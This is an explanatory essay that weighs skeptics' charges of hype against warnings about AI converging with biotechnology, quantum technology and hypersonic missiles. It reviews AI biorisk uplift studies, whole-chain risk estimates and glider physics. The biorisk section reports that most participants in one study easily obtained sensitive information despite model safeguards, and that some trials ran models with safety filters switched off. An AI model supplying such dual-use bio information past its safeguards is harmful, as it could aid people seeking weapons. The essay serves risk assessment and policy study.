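# Skeptics who call warnings about AI and technology convergence hype or threat inflation

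## What do the warnings claim, and what does it mean to call them compounded hype?

Technology convergence is the combination of separately developed technologies so that advances in one extend what another can do. The smartphone, for example, combined fast processors, mobile networks and app stores, and changed both daily life and the work of defending computer systems. Since the early 2010s, some security researchers have warned that other combinations will create greater dangers than each technology poses alone. Nearly all of these warnings involve artificial intelligence combined with biotechnology, quantum technology, space systems or hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

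Skeptics reply that much of this is hype, or threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. A more specific charge is compounded hype, which means that a warning rests on several doubtful claims. Since all of them must be true for the danger to arise, the warning as a whole is more doubtful than any one of them. Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on the warning.

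### Who has warned of what

In *Convergent Technologies and Future Strategic Security Threats*, published in a US military journal, McCreight (2013) gave one of the boldest versions of the warning. He expected genomics, neuroscience, nanoscience, robotics, cybernetics and AI to blend into what he called metatechnologies, a shift at least as significant as aviation or the atomic bomb. Cybernetics and robotics might produce fighters whom conventional weapons could not stop. Neuroscience, nanoscience and genomics might together produce airborne devices small enough to lodge in the brain and steer a person's thoughts. He estimated that major elements of this blending would occur by 2023. This came true in a loose sense, since biologists now routinely use AI, but neither weapon has appeared. The forecast is hard to check because the technologies can blend without producing the dangers he warned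 about.

In *Bio Plus X*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) took a narrower subject, the combination of biology with AI, with 3D printing and with robotics. They warn that machines could take over steps in making a biological weapon that once needed a trained person's hands or judgment, and that biological data in digital form becomes a target for hackers. But they also write that the effect on biological weapons "should not be exaggerated", because the work still demands expertise that most actors lack.

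For *Securing converged technologies*, written for the British government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) interviewed 16 experts, most of them from cyber security, and held a workshop with four more. When asked which technologies would converge, the experts named only pairs, most often AI with quantum technology, but also AI with biotechnology, AI with weaponry, and biotechnology with military processes. They relied on lists that NATO and the European Union had already published, and added no technology of their own. They saw more risks than opportunities but had trouble saying what the risks were. Dwyer and Brough drew the sample from their own contacts and do not claim it is representative. Still, if security experts mostly repeat official lists, the fact that many institutions name the same combination is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

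The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has since published a primer on the combination of AI and quantum technology, *Entangled Frontiers*. In it, Wenting He (2026) writes that the two fields speed each other up and may together yield capabilities neither could achieve alone. She highlights navigation without satellites, cyber operations and drones. She also calls the military implications largely speculative and expects near- and medium-term effects to be incremental.

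Other organisations warn about a wider range of dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* uses "convergence" to mean AI's power to amplify biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* adds space, claiming that escalation becomes harder to predict as cyber, space, AI and disinformation capabilities converge.

The people giving these warnings mean different things by "convergence." Brockmann and colleagues found no agreed definition and settled on a spectrum, running from chemistry and biology, which already overlap heavily, to pairs of fields that meet only in single applications, such as printing living tissue. They do not assume that technologies will merge. Convergence in this sense is easy to demonstrate and need not be alarming. McCreight's sense includes the arrival of something new and powerful, which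 requires much stronger evidence. A warning inflates the threat if its evidence supports only the first sense but its conclusions depend on the second, even if everything it says about the technology is true. This criticism applies far more to McCreight than to Brockmann and colleagues or Wenting He, who state most of the skeptics' reservations themselves.

### Four complaints that get run together

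Whether someone has inflated a threat depends on the evidence available when they spoke, so a warning can be well founded even if the threat never materializes, or careless even if it does. Critics tend to use "hype" for several different complaints, each of which needs different evidence.

One complaint is that the technology will not work as claimed, a dispute that measurements and physics can settle. According to Wenting He, for example, today's best superconducting quantum processors make errors in roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of operations on pairs of qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Useful work in chemistry or materials science will probably need an error rate near 0.0001 percent, a thousand to ten thousand times lower. No one has shown a quantum machine learning model that beats the best ordinary AI outside the laboratory.

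A critic may instead grant that the technology works but deny that it adds much to what people can already do. The US Army War College's *2024 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2024) judges a technology against the alternatives it displaces, and finds that hypersonic missiles are not clearly better than existing ones. It also says that technologies can be more disruptive together than separately, so this test does not always favour the skeptic. One of the British interviewees doubted that even a phone containing both AI software and a quantum device would be a real combination, because the parts would be "still isolated from each other". Testing this criticism requires comparing the combination with the best available substitute.

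Disputing a warning's date is different from disputing the rest of it. McCreight dismissed people who put the threat 25 years away, calling their attitude closer to gambling than to strategic analysis. But they may agree with everything else in the warning and conclude only that preparations can be made later or more cheaply. Forecasts of delay can also be wrong. Some of the British interviewees put the effects of quantum technology more than 15 years off, and Dwyer and Brough noted that Microsoft's claims of progress, made while they were writing, already put that in question.

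Another complaint is that the people giving the warnings gain from alarm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the US Department of Defense, the AI company Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. Knowing who funds the research can help explain why a subject gets so much attention, but it cannot show that a given claim is false, and these funders hardly share one interest.

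It helps to keep the complaints apart because a good objection to one warning may not apply to another. The error rates of quantum computers are a good reason to doubt warnings about quantum code-breaking next year, but they have no bearing on magnetic navigation, which uses AI to filter the noise from quantum sensors. Companies have already begun to sell magnetic navigation systems.

### From "if" to "then"

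The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described how a doubtful possibility turns into a demand for action. His target was ethical debate about human enhancement through nanotechnology, including talk of immortality and machines that read thoughts. The argument runs like this:

1. A speaker opens with an "if": suppose that some technology becomes possible.
2. The speaker continues with a "then": a consequence so serious that it demands attention now.
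3. Somewhere between the two halves the "if" drops out. What was barely possible at the start of the sentence looks inevitable by the end, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".
4. People now spend concern on the imagined future. Concern is scarce, so they take it from developments already under way.

Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. It is reasonable to say that if we could defeat ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was a kind of killing, but not to accuse anyone who doubts the research today of complicity in murder. People move from the first claim to the second because they haven't asked what present conditions would have to hold for the "if" to come true. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and only then argued about remedies.

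He also describes a confusion between physical and technical possibility that makes the "if" easier to drop. Many things are physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids them, but far fewer are technically possible, meaning that people can build them. For example, McCreight writes in his essay that researchers may disagree about how long or how hard the blending of technologies would be, but "few are saying it is impossible to attain". Within a few pages, he treats it as a top priority for the Pentagon.

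Applying Nordmann's argument to weapons goes only slightly beyond what he wrote, because he and McCreight were both reacting to the same American programme of the early 2000s. It promised to improve human performance by combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue that discussing irrelevant concerns uses up attention that could have achieved something elsewhere. They were responding to the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. While ethicists debated devices that might one day read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and can also alter a patient's mood or personality. Nordmann and Rip also think that worried discussion lends credibility to the technology's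 most extravagant promises.

The opportunity-cost argument is right that attention is scarce, but attention should go where it does the most good, which may not be the nearest problem. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can recommend preparing for it even when it is unlikely. A rule that admits only credible scenarios would exclude some of those cases. It would also leave researchers without guidance at the stage when they can most easily change direction. McCreight makes a cruder form of this point when he says that dismissing his scenarios means dismissing every threat of low probability and high consequence. He is wrong, because one can take such threats seriously as a class and still want a rough probability for each, which McCreight does not give. A chance of one in thirty calls for a very different budget from a chance of one in thirty million.

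One of Nordmann's own examples of bad reasoning also shows a risk of following his rule. It is a 2006 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so the alternative deserves thought. Nordmann saw this as an attempt to get from "we cannot rule it out" to "we must take it seriously". By May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) could describe AI systems in general use that write and debug software and help plan multi-step scientific work. Bostrom's inference may have been weak, but anyone who put the subject aside in 2007 for that reason would have started late on it.

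The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald agrees that much speculation is not applied ethics and should not be presented as such, but he defends it as a way to explore what assumptions about the future rest on and how well supported they are. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School argues similarly that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should stay and the less it should recommend. Wenting He's primer more or less follows this principle. She describes what AI and quantum technology might do together, asks for continued monitoring, and declines to propose specific rules because the field is too young.

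This seems the best way to settle the dispute for most convergence warnings, but it works only if the evidence will arrive before the danger does. The Federation of American Scientists asks policymakers to check whether it will, and argues that waiting for definitive evidence may carry its own risks.

### What multiplication can and cannot prove

The charge of compounded hype is basically a claim about arithmetic, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a harm requires five steps: design, materials, production, delivery and escape from detection. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing all five is the product of their individual chances.

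| Invented assumption | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 0.5 each | about 0.03 |
| The same, but AI raises two of the steps to 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Three independent routes to the harm, each at 0.03 | about 0.09 |
| One common cause makes all five steps easy or all five hard | about 0.18 |

The top row shows the skeptic's case. A listener who thinks each step has a 50 percent chance of happening may think the conclusion does too, when the right figure is 3 percent. People make this mistake with stories that have many plausible parts.

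In the next row, AI has helped with two steps, which makes the harm about 2.6 times as likely as before, though still unlikely at 8 percent. A skeptic who cites the 8 percent and an alarmed official who cites the increase are both correct, and which figure matters more depends on how bad the harm is. In the third row, the attacker has alternative paths, so ruling out one as improbable does not rule out the outcome.

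In the last row, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that some single development, such as a very capable AI assistant, makes every step easy, with a 0.9 chance of success. Otherwise every step is hard, with a chance of about 0.33. Averaged over the two cases, each step still has a 0.5 chance, as in the top row, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.33⁵, or about 0.18, nearly six times higher. Someone who estimated each step separately and multiplied the results would miss this increase. The correct method is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded.

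Warnings about AI convergence are very often claims, stated or implied, about a common cause. The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three at once. If AI raised each factor by a fifth (another invented figure), the product would rise by 73 percent. Both sides therefore multiply, but they disagree about whether AI eases many steps together, and the formula can't settle that.

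A good answer for skeptics is to look for a step that AI does not ease. If one necessary step has a probability that stays at 0.05 however good the software becomes, the probability of the whole chain can never exceed 0.05, even if the other four steps are certain. The expertise that Brockmann and colleagues describe would be such a step if AI could not supply it. Dependence between steps can also make the whole chain less likely. For example, a larger group may have more of the skills it needs but be easier for the police to notice, so success at one step makes failure at another more likely.

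Skeptics cannot show that a warning is improbable just by counting the steps it depends on. Ten steps with a probability of 0.5 each multiply to about 0.001, but the analyst chooses how many steps to list. If an analyst splits a 0.5 step into two equally likely, independent steps, each needs a probability of about 0.71. Otherwise the total falls only because the list is longer.

Wenting He describes a long-term scenario in which quantum sensors pick up faint signals, quantum links carry them, AI running on quantum computers interprets them, and autonomous weapons platforms respond. Each step depends on the one before, and several need hardware that does not yet exist. Progress on these steps also has a partly common cause, because AI already helps engineers filter sensor noise and is a promising tool for correcting computing errors and lost signals. Nobody can work out the probability of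 the whole scenario from either fact.

### Critics of convergence as such

Few writers attack the idea of convergence itself rather than one technology or pairing. Nordmann comes closest among the named critics, since he objects to blanket appeals to nanotechnology, biotechnology and their convergence. The bluntest remarks come from the anonymous experts in the British study. One listed "policy convergence" among the passing buzzwords of government and called it "kind of empty words". Another complained of "flat pack" futures, assembled by slotting capabilities together without considering the markets, institutions and old equipment they must fit into. A third did not think convergence was a security problem in itself, and blamed companies that merge products too quickly to make money. Only a handful of people made these remarks, and Dwyer and Brough report that most participants took the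 difficulty of managing convergence seriously.

The detailed technical case for skepticism comes from studies of narrower subjects. Peppin and colleagues (2024) study AI combined with biology only, and Tracy and Wright (2020) study only hypersonic gliders, without AI. Readers who use either study against convergence warnings in general are making their own inference, and the two studies do not support it equally. Peppin and colleagues examine an actual combination of technologies, so their findings bear directly on at least one convergence warning. Tracy and Wright's findings bear only on warnings that involve gliders. If gliders perform worse than advertised, any warning that depends on their performance is weaker, but a warning about AI and quantum navigation is unaffected.

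## How strong is the evidence that AI makes biological attack more likely?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research published by December 2024 on whether AI makes biological attack more likely. They presented the paper in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The systems they covered included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so the paper is best read as a judgment on the evidence available at the time.

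They asked whether the warnings rest on a sound threat model and whether the methods for testing it are robust. A threat model is a stated account of who could cause the harm, by what steps and with what means. Most published work used one of two threat models. In the information model, a language model such as ChatGPT helps someone learn about and plan an attack, which would enable more people to attempt one. In the design model, an attacker uses biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. These tools would mostly help people who are already skilled, and might let them make something worse than what exists in nature.

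Peppin and colleagues concluded that the AI systems available at the time posed no immediate risk by either route. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain from intention to harm, that attention shift from general-purpose AI to models built for biology, and that governments improve threat models and tests before relying on or requiring them. But they also wrote that dismissing AI's potential to add to biological risk "would be irresponsible".

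### Four small studies

The evidence on the information model came from four studies, one each by Soice and colleagues, the research organisation RAND, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. All four looked for uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI system.

| Study | Participants | Compared with internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
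| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Three groups of three or four students with no scientific training | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied knowledge of biology and AI | Yes | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

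Soice and colleagues reached the most alarming conclusion, and their study had the weakest design. Their students found out a good deal with AI, but the study did not test what similar students could find with a search engine. It therefore could not measure marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools allow. The RAND and OpenAI studies included this comparison, and neither showed a clear effect.

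That result doesn't show that AI had no effect. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. When a small study finds no significant difference, its data may be compatible with a large effect as well as with none. RAND's sample was smaller than it looks because the researchers scored plans written by groups, which left fewer than 45 results to compare.

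Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small and that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. But they go from "no significant difference" to the stronger claim that language models do "not meaningfully increase the risk". They also state that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which is a fair demand to make of someone predicting catastrophe. But weak studies that find no significant difference only leave the prediction unproven.

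### The argument from later stages

The paper's better argument is about what happens after an attacker has the information. The attacker still has to turn an idea into biological data, make a living agent from the data, grow and test it, and release it. The four studies covered only the early part of this chain. Peppin and colleagues asked for whole-chain analysis, which assesses every stage from intention to harm.

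Several of the later stages depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. They also require materials, equipment and a working laboratory. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. In late 2024, OpenAI similarly found that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack.

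Peppin and colleagues stressed that biological AI tools often disappointed their legitimate users. For example, the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts had proved less useful in drug design than structures measured by experiment. The researchers expected progress to be slower and harder to predict than in other kinds of AI, because biological data is expensive to produce and companies own much of it. They thought the risk was mainly confined to states and other sophisticated users.

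The laboratory stages limit the whole chain only if AI cannot make them easier, and in 2024 nobody had yet tested whether it could. Peppin and colleagues say a table of skills and resources shows that biological tools do not overcome the barriers, but they adapted the table from a 2018 US National Academies report, published before most of these tools existed. They also say they know of no study linking AI's help with information to success at any later stage.

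### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a study in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work alone on harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

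Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This result appears to strongly support the skeptics. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it, so their forecast for the AI group was far too high.

However, because so few people finished, the trial provided little information about the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that with 153 participants, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. RAND's trial was smaller, with 45 participants.

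Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers had not planned this pooled analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is the best available estimate of how AI of that period affected a beginner's performance in the lab.

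The trial also only partly supports the argument from tacit knowledge. Nearly everyone failed to complete the whole sequence, as that argument predicts. But growing cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor, was much easier than expected, and 55 percent of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Apparently some knowledge that is hard to write down is fairly easy to film. If so, the barrier was already lower than researchers had assumed, and AI had little to do with that.

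Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and simplified some of the work.

### Much larger effects on a computer

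AI makes a far bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 novices, but this effect was large enough to detect even in a sample that small.

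The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. Zhang and colleagues also cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology problems. A leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the test, even within the experts' own specialties.

These results make the paper's claim about information outdated. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues could quote a US government commission as saying that language models offered nothing significant beyond what was already on the internet. By mid-2025, a beginner with AI could answer questions that a beginner with a search engine could not. The results also weaken the paper's advice to concentrate on models built for biology, because general-purpose systems produced them.

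Their warning against inferring an attack from a test score has held up much better. Roughly the same generation of models gave novices a fourfold advantage on written problems and perhaps a 1.4-fold advantage in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that beginners may be unable to tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. If so, the gap could shrink as models make fewer mistakes or guide users without relying on them to ask good questions, though users would still need equipment.

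### Why developers tightened their safeguards

Within months of the paper by Peppin and colleagues, two of the companies whose findings it cited, OpenAI and Anthropic, became more worried. This change is the main reply to the paper in the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity*, which notes that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its "high risk" level for biology. OpenAI warned that they were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because novices using the model in internal trials did notably better at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons.

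A company's decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence than a trial. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had as few as eight to ten participants, so a skeptic can fairly complain that developers acted on data no better than the data Peppin and colleagues had found inadequate. Scientists should wait for good evidence before concluding that AI increases the risk, but a company about to release a model has to decide now whether to add safeguards. Wrongly adding one means refusing some requests from honest biologists, which does much less harm than wrongly leaving one out.

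The safeguards looked weak at that stage. Nearly 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models.

### An estimate for the whole chain

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempted the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues had asked for. The subject is narrow: one person, or a very small group, who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. States, larger organisations and agents that do not spread from person to person are left out. Righetti's model works through the chain in order:

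1. How many people are there at each level of scientific training?
2. What share of them could make a virus in a laboratory?
3. What share would the authorities still catch or stop?
4. How many would try in a given year?
5. How often would an attack grow into an epidemic?
6. How many people would then die?

Righetti first estimates the risk without advanced AI help, then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza. The second is that an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. If both happen and nobody adds new protections, the estimated number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0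 percent. The chance rises less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less inclined to try than trained biologists are.

Even after that increase, there would be a 99 percent chance of no such epidemic in a given year. But the increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, and a constant annual risk of 1 percent would add up to nearly 10 percent over a decade. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, estimating that the annual chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

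These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year, and the low end equals the central estimate without AI. Much of the input is expert judgment, and experts did poorly at predicting the result of the laboratory trial. The model does well to keep its conclusion conditional on its assumptions, which Nordmann complained that speculative warnings fail to do. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which of the six numbers they think is wrong.

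The trial by Hong and colleagues, of which Righetti was a senior author, is the closest thing to a test of whether AI has met the laboratory threshold. Models from mid-2025 fell short, since people with AI completed the sequence slightly less often than people without it. That result supports the skeptics about those models, but it doesn't establish whether the models of late 2026 would also fall short.

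### The dispute of September 2026

In August, The New York Times (2026) reported that scientists at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had used AI to design the genomes of new viruses. They made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which produced working viruses. These are no danger to people, because they resemble a natural virus that infects only bacteria. But the work makes Peppin and colleagues' description of what biological tools can do out of date. They had written that the tools still underperformed at core tasks and so had limited ability to propose new pathogens.

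The argument became much more intense in September. *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* (2026), Jessica Hamzelou's article for MIT Technology Review, traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The catastrophes they feared included an AI-assisted biological weapon, though Hamzelou notes that quite a few scientists think current precautions are adequate.

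*Several researchers say "AI doomsday" claims are exaggerated* (2026), from the Chinese site ifeng, summarises Business Insider's interviews with several people who thought the fears exaggerated. Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses, said that someone must still assemble an AI-written sequence in a laboratory and produce the virus. He said they must then test it at length to learn whether it can reproduce, spread and escape the immune system, which nobody can determine on a computer. Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, said that anyone who equates a blueprint with a manufactured virus is either lying for attention or ignorant. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, the AI company where Peppin worked, thought the wider debate about AI and human survival had drifted into science fiction.

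Levskaya's point is correct, and the Arc Institute's experiment illustrates it, since skilled people in a proper laboratory did the physical work. But the experiment also shows that such people can turn an AI design into a working virus. Levskaya's objection is strong against the idea that a chatbot will let anyone make a pandemic at home, but much weaker against the idea that AI could help a state programme or a trained scientist with a laboratory. Even for them, a virus that infects bacteria is far easier to develop than one that spreads among people, because researchers can quickly see whether it works.

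Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives some evidence about who is trying to use AI for biological attacks. It describes misuse of Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five cases involved biological research that could have peaceful or harmful uses, and that Anthropic banned the accounts. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) adds that the users had hidden which countries they were in. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in an article Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), writes that one case may have had links to a state or military research group.

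The cases are evidence of demand, but they do not show that Claude gave these users anything they could not have found elsewhere, or that anyone came close to making a weapon. Some of the work might have been legitimate. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Anthropic as conceding that one blocked proposal could have served vaccine research. Fox Business describes the people involved as researchers, which complicates both sides' arguments, because the best trials and most of the argument about tacit knowledge concern beginners. People who already have the skills and the laboratory may gain more from AI, or may need it less, and a trial of beginners cannot show which.

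Jetelina herself takes a middle position. She thinks AI has lowered the barriers to knowledge, but expects physical work with pathogens to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She also argues that viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious and rarely both, which makes it hard to design a more dangerous one. This tendency has exceptions, most obviously smallpox. She lists as an open question how much of the remaining barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time.

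People who answer the skeptics mostly accept that there is a gap between designing a pathogen and making one, and argue about what to do while it lasts. Guerra (2026) in *Newly created viruses are a warning* wants governments to build several layers of defence before the capability becomes "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". Controls on AI models alone would be hard to get right. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* points out that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help make a weapon, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also obstruct medical research.

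If the skeptics are right that the physical stages still stop most attackers, much of the effort would be better directed at guarding those stages, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures would be useful even against an attacker who never used AI, and nobody has to settle how much AI helps before adopting them.

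## Do hypersonic missiles perform as the warnings said?

In the late 2010s, officials and journalists made three claims about hypersonic missiles: they would arrive far sooner than existing missiles, warning systems would hardly detect them, and nothing could stop them. The first two are mostly questions of physics, which outsiders can check with a computer model. The war in Ukraine has partly tested the third. These claims matter to the debate about AI because some analysts argue that such fast weapons leave leaders no time to think and so force states to hand decisions to machines.

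### How a glider flies

Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, checked the first two claims for hypersonic gliders that cross between continents. They divide the flight into six phases:

1. **Boost.** A rocket accelerates the glider, runs out of fuel and drops away.
2. **Ballistic.** The glider coasts above the atmosphere under gravity alone.
3. **Reentry.** It falls back into the upper atmosphere.
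4. **Pull-up.** It uses lift from the air to level off.
5. **Glide.** It flies nearly level, without an engine, tens of kilometres up.
6. **Terminal.** It dives at the target.

A ballistic missile goes through much the same first two phases, but then spends most of the trip in space, where there is almost no air to slow it. A glider needs air to hold it up, and anything that produces lift also produces drag. In the model, pull-up alone slows the glider from 7.1 km/s to 6.1 km/s.

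In a 2023 follow-up, Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Weapons*, they give a simple formula for the drag during the glide:

drag = weight × (1 − v²/vₑ²) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio)

Here v is the glider's speed and vₑ, about 8 km/s, is the speed at which it would circle the Earth without lift. Drag increases as the glider slows down, because a slower glider needs more lift to stay up. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, drag is about 17 percent of the glider's weight at 6 km/s and about 33 percent at 3 km/s.

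### Speed and visibility

Tracy and Wright based their simulated glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. They gave it a mass of 1,000 kg and took its lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 from the flight tests. Their simulation includes gravity, lift, drag and the apparent centrifugal force of flying around a curved Earth. They then simulated a ballistic warhead of the same mass, launched by the same rocket, a Minotaur IV, on two paths. One was the usual high arc, which climbs more than 1,000 km and uses the least energy. The other was a depressed trajectory, a low, flat path that reaches the target sooner.

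A hypersonic glider that starts its glide at 6 km/s slows to half that speed after 6,000 km. Its whole flight from western Russia to the eastern United States takes about 25 minutes, slightly less than a ballistic missile takes on its usual arc and slightly more than one takes on a depressed trajectory.

Tracy and Wright say in summary that hypersonic missiles are slower than ballistic missiles over intercontinental distances. This slightly overstates the case, since a hypersonic glider is faster than a ballistic missile on its usual arc. But the difference is small either way, and a state that needed to strike sooner could fire a ballistic missile on a lower path if the rocket had energy to spare.

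Satellites can detect a hypersonic glider because air heats its surface to well over 1,000°C, which makes it glow in the infrared. The older American warning satellites, in service since the 1970s, can detect sources as faint as roughly 20 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power radiated in a given direction. Physicists estimated that threshold from the satellites' detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. A glider that starts its glide at 6 km/s stays above the threshold for the first 19 minutes, which cover about three quarters of its maximum glide range. Newer satellites would probably detect it for nearly the whole glide. By the time they lost it, it could fly only about 400 km further forward or 200 km to the side.

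This second result is less certain than the first. The newer satellites' sensitivity is not public, so Tracy and Wright relied on a 2004 study of a similar hypothetical system. The result also applies only to countries with such satellites, which at the time meant the United States and Russia, with China reportedly building its own. The curve of the Earth prevents ground radar from detecting a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres, so a country that depends on radar would lose warning time.

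### Two misleading comparisons

Tracy and Wright also asked where the exaggerated claims came from, and traced two of them to American officials.

In 2019, a senator asked the head of US Strategic Command how long a Russian hypersonic weapon would take to reach the United States. He answered that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that, depending on where it is launched from". Thirty minutes is the time for a missile fired from Russia on the usual arc. Cutting that to 15 requires a launch from much closer, and a ballistic missile fired from there would also arrive sooner. *America Needs a Dead Hand*, an Air University article that warns about hypersonic weapons, gives about 15 minutes for an ordinary submarine-launched ballistic missile. The general did mention the launch point, so his answer was defensible as worded, but a listener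 would naturally have credited the shorter flight time to the technology.

In 2020, the Pentagon's head of research said that hypersonic missiles were "20 times dimmer, or more" than the targets its satellites could track. Tracy and Wright reply that he compared the glider with the exhaust plume of a large rocket, when the relevant comparison is with the faintest target the satellites can detect. Such a plume emits more than 1,000 kilowatts per steradian. A twentieth of that is more than 50, well above the detection threshold of 20, although the figures may cover different parts of the infrared spectrum. The satellites would in any case see the launch, because a large rocket also carries the glider up.

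The officials had one better argument for new satellites, which is that guiding an interceptor to a missile takes much more precision than detecting an attack. Wright and Tracy acknowledged in 2023 that existing satellites may not be good enough to guide interceptors.

They attribute the misleading comparisons to the Defense Department's interest in winning support for its programmes, and say it helped that nearly everyone in the country who understands hypersonic flight works for the department or is funded by it. Their evidence shows that the comparisons mislead, but not that the officials meant them to.

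### What gliders are good for

Tracy and Wright call gliders "evolutionary—not revolutionary", but they concede that gliders have advantages. A glider can change course mid-flight. It can also fly underneath defences that work only in space, such as the American interceptors that cannot hit anything below about 100 km.

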